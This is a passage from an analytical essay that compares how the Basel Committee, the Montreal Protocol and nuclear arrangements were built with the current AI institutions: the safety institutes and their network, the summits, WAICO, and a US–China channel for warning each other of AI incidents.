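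Fischer warned that the inspections had depended largely on American initiative and support. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026) argues that growing competition among the great powers is eroding the whole system.

### Bank supervisors and the two largest financial centres

The Basel Committee grew out of the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized bank in Cologne that had lost heavily in currency trading. German authorities closed it on the afternoon of 26 June 1974. Other banks had already paid it German marks that day, but it was still morning in New York, and they never received the dollars they were owed in return. The failure showed that one country's supervisors could close a bank and leave banks in other countries with the losses.

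The central bank governors of ten large economies (the Group of Ten) set up a committee of bank supervisors before the end of 1974, and it first met in February 1975. A smaller group of European supervisors had already been meeting informally since 1972. The governors did not create an international supervisor or negotiate a treaty.

The committee worked well at first because its initial task was close to a coordination problem. In 1975 it agreed on how home and host countries would divide the supervision of a bank's foreign offices. Supervisors had little reason to break such a rule, though they could disagree about what it covered. When Italy's Banco Ambrosiano collapsed in 1982, neither Italy nor Luxembourg accepted responsibility for its Luxembourg subsidiary. The committee revised the agreement the following year.

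Capital requirements were harder to agree on. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, and it usually costs more than borrowed money. A country that requires less of it gives its banks an advantage over foreign competitors, so each regulator is tempted to be lenient. In August 1982, Mexico announced that it could not pay its debts, which exposed how little capital many large American banks had. Congress told US regulators to raise the requirements and to encourage other countries to do the same. American banks complained that Japanese banks would undercut them if only the US raised its requirements.

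The committee discussed the subject for several years without agreeing on a common minimum. In January 1987 the United States and Britain lost patience and announced a joint standard. Banks from other countries needed to operate in New York and London, so they had to expect the two governments to apply it to them too. Japan reached an agreement with the two governments later that year, and the whole committee approved an accord in July 1988, 14 years after Herstatt.

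Under the accord, banks had to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank that lent $100 million to companies needed $8 million of capital. The same amount in home mortgages counted at half weight, so it required $4 million, while loans to the governments of most rich countries required none.

The supervisors had supplied much of the technical work and a place to settle the details, but the threat from Britain and the United States, the two largest financial centres, ended the deadlock. This is Gruber's "go-it-alone power", since the two countries could impose the standard on much of the market whether or not others agreed. The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that American politicians mainly wanted to shift the costs of regulation onto foreign banks, particularly Japanese ones. Their argument may be too cynical, because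 better-capitalised banks also make the system safer, but it fits the order of events better than the idea that experts simply persuaded one another. Slaughter reports a compatible finding from Raustiala, who expects countries to converge on one regulator's model when regulatory power is highly concentrated.

A revised accord in 2004 let large banks use their own models to estimate risk. Lehman Brothers reported capital well above the usual minimum a few days before it collapsed in September 2008. After the crisis, the committee invited China, India, Brazil and other G20 members to join. Its new standards, which the G20's leaders endorsed in 2010, raised the minimum for the best kind of capital from 2 per cent of risk-weighted assets to 4.5 per cent, plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent. Since 2012 the committee has checked whether members' national rules match the standards, and it publishes the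 results.

This was growth through a network, though political leaders demanded much of it. The committee still cannot order a government to comply. For example, it finished the last major part of the new standards in 2017, but Britain later postponed most of that part until 2027.

### Ozone: scientists, an American president and a chemical company

The ozone layer in the upper atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, threatened it. CFCs drift upward until sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

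Several governments acted on this theory before anyone had observed serious damage. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. The UN Environment Programme brought scientists and officials together, and formal negotiations began in 1982. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted other countries to restrict spray cans too, while the European Community, whose chemical companies exported CFCs, preferred a cap on production capacity. The two sides could not agree, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members only to research, sharing information and general cooperation.

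Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. The discovery made headlines and gave the talks new urgency, though scientists had not yet established the cause of the loss. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, far less than the 95 per cent cut the United States had initially proposed. Aircraft measurements that month pointed strongly to chlorine as the cause, but the results came out after the signing.

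Peter Haas has argued that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials was decisive. This community was influential in Washington, where Reagan sided with the negotiators over some members of his administration who opposed strict limits. But scientists had been giving roughly the same warning for more than a decade, so an explanation of the 1987 Montreal Protocol also has to consider what the United States and its companies stood to gain.

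In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion over the following decades and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had reduced its CFCs, the benefits to the United States would have been more than $1.3 trillion. The exact figures depend on how one values lives far in the future, but the benefits far exceed the cost. If these estimates were even roughly right, the United States did better by complying whatever other countries did, whereas in the earlier enforcement problem each side always did better by cheating.

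Industry had resisted regulation for years, but by 1986 American producers expected stricter rules at home and preferred limits that would also bind their European competitors. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, resumed its search for substitutes around this time. It promised to stop making CFCs only in March 1988, after the protocol was signed, so that promise cannot have caused the agreement. But companies that expected to sell substitutes had less reason to fight stricter limits later.

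Smaller and poorer countries still had a reason to stay out and keep using cheap CFCs. The protocol discouraged this by banning members from trading CFCs with non-members. The penalty was mild at first but grew with every country that joined, much as in the earlier example of ten states with different thresholds. In 1990 the members also created a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. China joined the following year and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty.

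The protocol also gave its members an unusual power to tighten the timetable for chemicals it already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a qualified majority can decide, and the decision binds countries that voted against it. The members have not had to use such a vote, but the provision let them strengthen the controls without a new ratification each time. In 1990 they replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996 for richer countries.

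This is closer to binding majority rule than anything the IAEA or the Basel Committee has, and the treaty behind it has only a small secretariat. But governments accepted it only for a short list of chemicals with affordable substitutes, where atmospheric measurements can reveal large-scale cheating. In 2018 scientists detected an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and other researchers traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the findings became public and China tightened enforcement.

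### Does it take a crisis?

We can now test Chesterman's claim that major institutional change requires a crisis. If he is right, we should find no major institution that began without one. We might also ask how often a crisis produces an institution, though he does not claim that it always does.

| Crisis | What governments did | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombings of Japan, 1945 | They failed to agree on the Baruch Plan and later founded the weaker IAEA | About 12 years |
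| Herstatt failure, 1974 | They created the Basel Committee | About six months |
| Chernobyl accident, 1986 | They adopted conventions on warning and assistance after nuclear accidents | Five months |
| Argentina's debt crisis, 2001 | They considered a bankruptcy procedure for states, which the International Monetary Fund had proposed, and dropped it in 2003 | Nothing founded |
| Fukushima accident, 2011 | They rejected a binding amendment to the nuclear safety convention and issued a declaration in 2015 | No new binding rules |

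The rules proposed after the Chernobyl and Fukushima nuclear accidents dealt with much the same subject but differed in how much they required of governments. The Soviet Union had been slow to warn its neighbours about Chernobyl, and governments could fix that with a rule that was easy to follow. The amendment proposed after Fukushima would have pressed countries to make expensive changes to old reactors, and the United States and Russia opposed it. A proposed bankruptcy procedure for states failed for a similar reason, since the United States and many lenders and borrowers preferred to handle defaults through contracts. In these cases a crisis put the problem on the agenda, but the interests of powerful states determined the outcome.

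Some institutions also began without an obvious crisis. The World Trade Organization opened in 1995 after more than seven years of ordinary bargaining, and governments signed the Vienna Convention before they knew about the ozone hole. Even the IAEA, one of Chesterman's own examples, opened almost 12 years after Hiroshima. Seventy states signed its statute on 26 October 1956 (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957, *Atoms for Peace*). A revolt against Soviet control had begun in Hungary three days earlier and the Suez war broke out three days later, but if anything, those crises threatened the agency's creation.

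Allowing such a long delay makes the claim too easy to confirm. Suppose major crises occurred at random, once a decade on average. The chance of at least one in the two years before any given date would be 1 − e⁻⁰·², or about 18 per cent. Over the previous 12 years it would be 1 − e⁻¹·², or about 70 per cent. Most institutions would therefore be founded within 12 years after a crisis even if crises had no effect on their founding.

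Chesterman could reply that he means the institutions of global order as a whole, and that an ozone convention or a trade organisation is not a change on that scale. That claim is more plausible, but it has little evidence beyond the League of Nations and the United Nations. Besides frightening people, the world wars destroyed or exhausted some great powers and left the winners able to set terms, which an accident or a bank failure does not do.

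These histories better support the more modest claim that a crisis can strengthen an existing institution. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led to wider inspections, the crash of 2008 led to higher capital requirements for banks, and confirmation that CFCs caused the ozone hole led to a full ban on them. In each case governments already had officials who knew the subject and an agreement they could amend. This fits Keohane's argument that founding an institution is harder than keeping one.

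It does not always happen. After the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran refused to let IAEA inspectors see them. American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 began a wider war, and a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened two months later. It ended in May without agreement among the treaty's 191 parties, the third such failure in a row (AP, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, 2026). In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found the parties still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

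## AI institutions built by officials and scientists

The national AI safety institutes are the closest counterpart in frontier AI to the Basel bank supervisors. They employ public officials who test AI models, compare methods with colleagues abroad and write joint guidance, all without a treaty. If authority over AI can grow out of such contacts, it should be growing among these institutes.

These officials, however, started from a weaker position than the Dutch and American environmental regulators in Slaughter's example, who already had legal powers when they began to meet. Even the network account's best AI case began with a political decision. Heads of government created the first AI institutes around the time of a summit, and the institutes formed their network only after political leaders had agreed that they should cooperate.

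### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and India, signed its declaration along with the European Union. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes at about the same time.

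At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders agreed that their institutes should work together on the science of testing. Sixteen companies separately and voluntarily promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they would set themselves.

The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. Chesterman reports that many attendees thought it resembled a trade show more than a forum on managing AI. More than 60 countries endorsed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes their refusal to the words "inclusive and sustainable". According to Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial* (2025), people briefed on the American decision said the United States refused because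 the text did not clearly separate democratic from authoritarian uses of AI and because China had signed it.

The fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, took place in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States and Britain, but the declaration dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI. The summits had gained signatories as their focus moved away from catastrophic risk. This resembles the dilution that Verdier expected in regulators' networks, although the Bletchley declaration was not binding either.

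Companies, academics and campaigners took part in all of this, but Natorski points out that only governments signed the summit declarations and that the host governments ran the preparations.

### Money, powers and access

The institutes differ a good deal in what they can do.

| | Money | Legal power over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year | None | Companies provide it voluntarily, often before release |
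| The US centre, now called CAISSI | $10 million a year | None of its own | Companies provide it under non-binding agreements |
| The European AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | It can fine companies that break the EU's AI Act | It can demand access to models on the European market |

The United States has most of the leading AI developers, but its testing centre's budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by La Nación. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years.

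In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed to develop safety tests together. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that let the US institute test their models before and after release. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that these were not legally binding. The regulators Slaughter describes also relied on memoranda, but a securities regulator that signs one can already compel a broker at home to hand over records, while the AI institutes needed the companies' consent to test their models.

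The US centre had no law of its own to protect it. In June 2026 a House of Representatives committee approved a bill to give it one, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Testing together

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Its mission statement (2024) described the members as technical organisations that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI. China had signed the Bletchley declaration but was not a member.

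The members needed common methods because a small change in a test can greatly alter its result. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of five. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20 per cent, while one that allows five attempts and counts any success will report about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵), if the attempts are independent. One government might then approve a model that another would want to hold back, although both had tested it on the same task.

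American, British and Singaporean experts completed the network's first joint exercise in time for the launch. They tested Llama 3.1, a downloadable model from Meta, on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. They found that small differences in method affected the scores.

Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025. Members tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including French, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about five kinds of harm, such as violent crime and breaches of privacy. The effectiveness of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. The members also had another AI model grade the answers, and its grades did not always match those of human reviewers.

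A third exercise, later in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyberattacks. The organisers were more interested in how to run such tests than in the scores.

Agreeing on common methods is a coordination problem, and the network handled it about as well as Slaughter's theory would predict. But the first two exercises used models that anyone could obtain, so they required little trust between governments or from companies. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, which was more demanding.

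In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as being for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, keep logs, and draw out a model's best performance. It builds mainly on guidance from the US standards agency, so here, too, others adopted an American approach. The guide does not specify what a government should do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

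The network still has fairly little formal structure. Guey and colleagues gave institutions one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The network scored three out of five, and the Bletchley and Seoul summits scored two each. They also rated the network's membership the narrowest of the 15 arrangements they compared.

### Who controls the officials

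The British institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025, days after Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. Cronicaweb reports that the institute also stopped working on bias and free speech, and describes the change as part of an attempt to move closer to the Trump administration. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* (2026) reports that the institute's consortium of about 280 outside organisations then dropped "safety" from its name as well. By the autumn of 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

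The network then became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) presented this as a new focus on long-term priorities and announced that Britain would coordinate the network, which the United States had originally chaired.

The new names are fairly weak evidence of political control. The British institute still studied the most serious risks and had the largest budget, and the network kept its ten members. An institute might even accept a new name to protect its work from a government that dislikes the old one.

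According to La Nación, the American centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October the White House planned to take in three of the centre's senior officials, as CNA reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The move may bring the centre more influence and money, as some people expect, but its foreign partners would then be working with the president's staff and would have fewer published results to check against their own.

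The clearest test came in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had examined them. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* (2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. The British institute's director wrote in a letter that nobody outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026). He added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the institute had not lost access entirely.

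The Americans reversed the policy in October. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change and credited it to a summit with King Charles at which ministers met technology executives. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit reported in *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* (2026).

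Three years of good relations between the two institutes did not protect Britain's access. A request from one White House office to the companies was enough to end it, the officials in the network had no part in the decision, and a minister had to win the access back. Governments control this network, though Slaughter never claimed that officials could work against their own leaders. The episode counts more against the stronger claim that habits of cooperation build up an authority that politicians find hard to undo.

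### A community of experts?

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review, the International AI Safety Report. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, and Britain's institute provides the secretariat. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. About 100 experts contributed to it, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers. A second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The United States supported the first edition but not the second.

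The report's contributors only partly fit Peter Haas's definition of an epistemic community. They agree on how to weigh evidence and on many facts about what models can do. But the first edition recorded wide disagreement among experts about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, which is one of the causal beliefs that matter most here. It also made no policy recommendations, because the governments had asked only for a summary of the science.

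A smaller group within this larger one fits the definition better. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems capable of cyberattacks (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). They shared a policy aim and a view of the danger, but nobody has shown that they speak for most of the field.

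Haas expected experts to gain influence by taking posts where officials make rules. Bengio, for example, chaired a working group that helped write the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Experts therefore shaped how a binding law works in practice, but only after European legislators had passed it.

Unlike the chemists who studied the ozone layer, AI researchers cannot settle their main dispute by measurement, because it concerns models that do not exist yet. They also have several competing summaries of the evidence. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) lists the British-funded report, a Singapore consensus on research priorities and a planned report from the Global South, and complains that such efforts have mostly proceeded in isolation. The UN's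 new scientific panel has since added another summary.

### Principles that spread

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019. According to Natorski, an informal group of experts nominated by governments and outside organisations wrote a draft, which government committees then revised and adopted. An OECD delegate told him that the South Korean chairman had steered the talks toward a text the United States could accept.

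The OECD's principles spread quickly. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) recount in *Global AI governance* that the leaders of the G20, including those of China and Russia, took up principles drawn from them. By 2024 the OECD text had 47 adherents, nine from outside the organisation.

The OECD's definition of an "AI system" became part of binding law, nearly unchanged, when the EU included it in its AI Act. This is the best example in AI of a soft standard becoming hard law, and it follows Slaughter's route closely because legislators who needed a text used one that other countries had already accepted. It was also about as easy as such cases get, since a shared definition makes trade simpler and does not in itself require any company to stop doing anything.

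In October 2023 the G7 group of rich democracies produced a more detailed code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima process. The code is voluntary, and each country may apply it in its own way. A Friends Group of supporters has grown to 54 states and the EU. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' own accounts of how they follow the code, whereas the Basel Committee checks its members' rules itself.

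Fourteen states and the EU founded the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 with defined members and its own governing structure. Guey and colleagues rate it four out of five for formality, higher than the institutes' network, but it was no more successful. Natorski reports that it suffered from an uncertain budget, an unclear mandate and the dominance of France and Canada. In 2024 its members integrated it further into the OECD.

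All these rules have spread mainly among governments that already agreed with one another. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while more than a hundred states belonged to none.

### More than a hundred institutions

A broader survey can show whether these bodies are typical. Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred international AI institutions for *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Geith set out the four features to be mapped in an earlier conference paper, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*: scale (the number of institutions), diversity (how much they differ in kind), density (how far they overlap) and hierarchy (whether some rank above others). His data cover 2015 to 2024.

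According to Guey and colleagues, who build on this work, its main findings are that the field has no hierarchy, that its institutions are concentrated in Europe, and that they are only weakly specialised, so many do much the same things.

This duplication fits poorly with the idea that states design each institution to solve a particular problem, since we would then expect them to divide up the work. It would make more sense if many groups of officials and experts had each started something without much regard for the others. But governments that want to be seen to act, or to host a summit, would also produce duplication. Telling these explanations apart would require histories of how the institutions were founded, because the coding only describes what they look like.

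Some scholars think the lack of a central institution is an advantage. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025) argues that it is too early to consolidate AI governance, because no single body could learn and adapt fast enough. Roberts and colleagues also favour strengthening existing institutions, though they describe the present regime complex as weak. Both arguments are stronger for sharing knowledge than for restraining a developer, because restraint requires someone with the authority to impose it.

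The data stop in 2024, so they exclude the UN panel, China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and everything that has happened to the institutes since they changed their names. The survey therefore covers a period when institutions were being founded rapidly, and cannot show how many of them lasted or gained powers.

### Where the process stopped

The AI institutes moved quickly through the early steps in Slaughter's account. They had regular contacts and written arrangements within about a year of Bletchley, and a modest common standard by July 2026. They have not reached the last step, which is rules they can enforce at home. The Basel Committee took 13 years to reach its capital accord, so the lack of binding rules does not show that a network only two years old has failed.

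But more time would not necessarily give most of the institutes the power they lack over companies at home, because closer relations with foreign colleagues will not provide it. Only a national legislature or government can, and the US government has so far preferred to use its powers directly and case by case.

The European AI Office is the only member that could take the last step alone, by requiring companies to test their models with the network's methods. A standard written by officials would then have legal force without a treaty. Companies that wanted to sell in Europe would have to comply, much as foreign banks had to accept the capital rules of New York and London. But the leading AI developers are outside the EU, so even if the Office kept a dangerous model off the European market, its developer could still train and use it at home.

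## AI institutions founded or proposed by governments

An international body could stop a developer from training a model only with permission from the government of the country where the training takes place. Since 2024, groups of governments have signed one treaty on AI and human rights and another to found an organisation, and have issued several declarations and appeals. In these documents, neither the United States nor China has given anyone else a say over what its companies train.

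| | Date | Who has joined or endorsed it | Notable absentees | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened for signature in September 2024 | Signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan | China | Binds states that ratify it, but has no inspectors or fines |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Created in August 2025 | All UN members may take part | None formally | Assessing evidence and holding discussions |
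| Pax Silica declaration | December 2025 | 24 signatories by June 2026, led by the United States | China | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Agreement signed on 16 July 2026 | 29 countries, including China, Russia and Brazil | The United States and its Western allies | Promoting cooperation |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | 22 leaders | The United States, China, Britain and France | None |
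| US–China incident channel | Agreed in September 2026 | The two governments | Every other country | Sending warnings |

### Treaties, panels and declarations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, wrote its convention to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Although the convention is a treaty, it hardly applies to training runs, because states may exempt their national security activities and it leaves out most research on systems that are not yet in use.

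The UN General Assembly created its two AI bodies together but gave them mandates of different lengths. The 40-member Scientific Panel has three years. The Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is mandated to meet only once more, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). In consultations for the Dialogue, governments ranked building AI capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. This helps explain why the UN has discussed access more than control. Specialists whom Brookings convened two weeks after the meeting were mostly optimistic. Some thought it had given governments of the Global South their first real chance to shape global AI governance, while others found it abstract.

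On 2 July, four days before the Dialogue opened, the head of the UN's telecommunications agency launched an AI for Good Global Commission with Rwanda's president and the chief executive of Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. This fits Johnson's finding that officials of existing organisations help design most new ones. But the commission's task is to widen access and build trust, not to regulate. Stokel-Walker reports that it has no members from civil society or universities, and that the UN broadband commission it is modelled on, set up in 2010, shows the limits of voluntary efforts.

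The US State Department launched Pax Silica, which deals with the supply of chips, AI and rare earths, in December 2025. Ten more partners joined at a summit in June 2026, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Panama. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of a "pro-growth" approach to AI. The most concrete project so far is a planned pilot with Panama's ports and customs service to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. Several Brookings participants questioned what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public framework or roadmap.

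China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. For a year no country formally announced that it would join, and then 29 signed together in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. China's foreign minister signed for his country, and the UN secretary-general attended, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, says the agreement describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes safe and equitable AI, but it doesn't mention any power over developers.

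Speakers at the Brookings meeting said WAICO was more about optics than commitments and had few African participants. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African signatories, about a third of the founders but less than a fifth of Africa's states. African states therefore make up a large share of WAICO's membership, but too few have joined for it to speak for the continent.

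### Fifteen arrangements on one map

A month before the signing, Guey and colleagues, based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other arrangements. They read each founding text for its emphasis on several principles, scored each emphasis 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of them in an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

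The index can range from −2 to +3. They also scored how broad the membership is, from 0 for a club to 1 for a body open to every state, and how formal the arrangement is, from 0 to 5. The table shows about half of their results.

| | Orientation | Breadth | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
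| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to combine membership open to any state, no test of members' values, and an agenda centred on development. They see it as a second pole in AI governance. WAICO's founders are responding to a real gap, since on Guey and colleagues' coding none of the eight Western or like-minded arrangements makes development central, while six of the other seven do.

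The claim that WAICO stands alone is less secure, partly because of how the index works. It adds three emphases and subtracts two, so an institution that stressed all five equally would score +1, not 0. UNESCO's recommendation, which is also open to everyone, scores +1. Guey and colleagues place UNESCO near the centre of their map, but it would share WAICO's corner if they drew the dividing line at zero.

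They also consider the objection that the UN's telecommunications agency already has universal membership and works to close the digital divide. They reply that it is a technical agency and not a general body for governing AI. But WAICO has so far mostly promised cooperation and help with building capacity, which is close to what a technical agency does.

Another difficulty is that the comparison sets WAICO's aspirations beside negotiated law. A government can put openness, equality and safety into an announcement without binding itself to anything, whereas treaty negotiators have to settle what each word obliges the parties to do. Guey and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore score formality separately. They also say that nobody has yet checked whether other coders would give the same scores. WAICO's breadth score of 1.00 is based on who may join, although its 29 founders are about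 15 per cent of the UN's members.

They predicted that WAICO's members would be mainly developing countries, that its agreement would set no political condition for entry, and that its membership would overlap little with that of the Global Partnership on AI. The signing supports the first prediction, since 22 of the 29 founders are African or Asian. The published summaries mention no political condition. At least two founders, Brazil and Serbia, also belong to the Global Partnership, which suggests that some governments would rather join both than choose between them.

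### Calls for something stronger

The 22 leaders who endorsed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026 wanted UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. This was the most ambitious request by any group of governments that year, and the leaders' countries host none of the leading developers. In Granovetter's model, these governments have low thresholds because they would give up little by joining. The American threshold matters most, followed by the Chinese, and neither government signed. Britain and France, two permanent members of the Security Council that might have pressed the others, did not sign either.

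In November, a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, called for a more modest step, talks on a framework for AI risks. The talks could lead to an institution, but a government can agree to them without deciding whether it wants one.

The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements, such as its Accord on Super Intelligence and the scheme in an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026. Under that scheme, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence, but the administration still held back Anthropic's models that same summer. This mix suggests that it wants to keep deciding case by case, which an international rule would limit.

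### A warning channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have dealt with AI mainly bilaterally. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not set one up. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) nevertheless credited the visit with making the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic.

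On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent then announced the dialogue's existence and said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

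Four days after the proposal, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to establish a channel for such incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue was to take place by November, according to the White House statement in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, though China's foreign ministry continued to call it AI.

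Two months later, the channel still lacked most features of an institution. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after a warning. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash.

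These details matter because the channel is meant for situations like the one Christopher LaRoche imagined in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in which AI agents get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He asked how one government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

The value of such an assurance depends partly on how often the state giving it would lie. Suppose American officials find Chinese AI agents in a power company's network and think an accident and an attack equally likely. If China warns of 80 per cent of its accidents, and would falsely claim an accident after 20 per cent of its attacks, a warning from Beijing raises the probability of an accident from 50 to 80 per cent (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2)). If China would make the false claim after 60 per cent of its attacks, the warning raises the probability only to about 57 per cent. Agreeing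 on how to send a warning is a coordination problem, but making the warning believable is harder, because an attacker gains by lying. Technical evidence, such as records of the agents' instructions, would help, but sharing it might reveal secrets.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In Washington the next day, Trump said the technology "may be too super" and that the two leaders would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The plan was still a change for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help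 China win.

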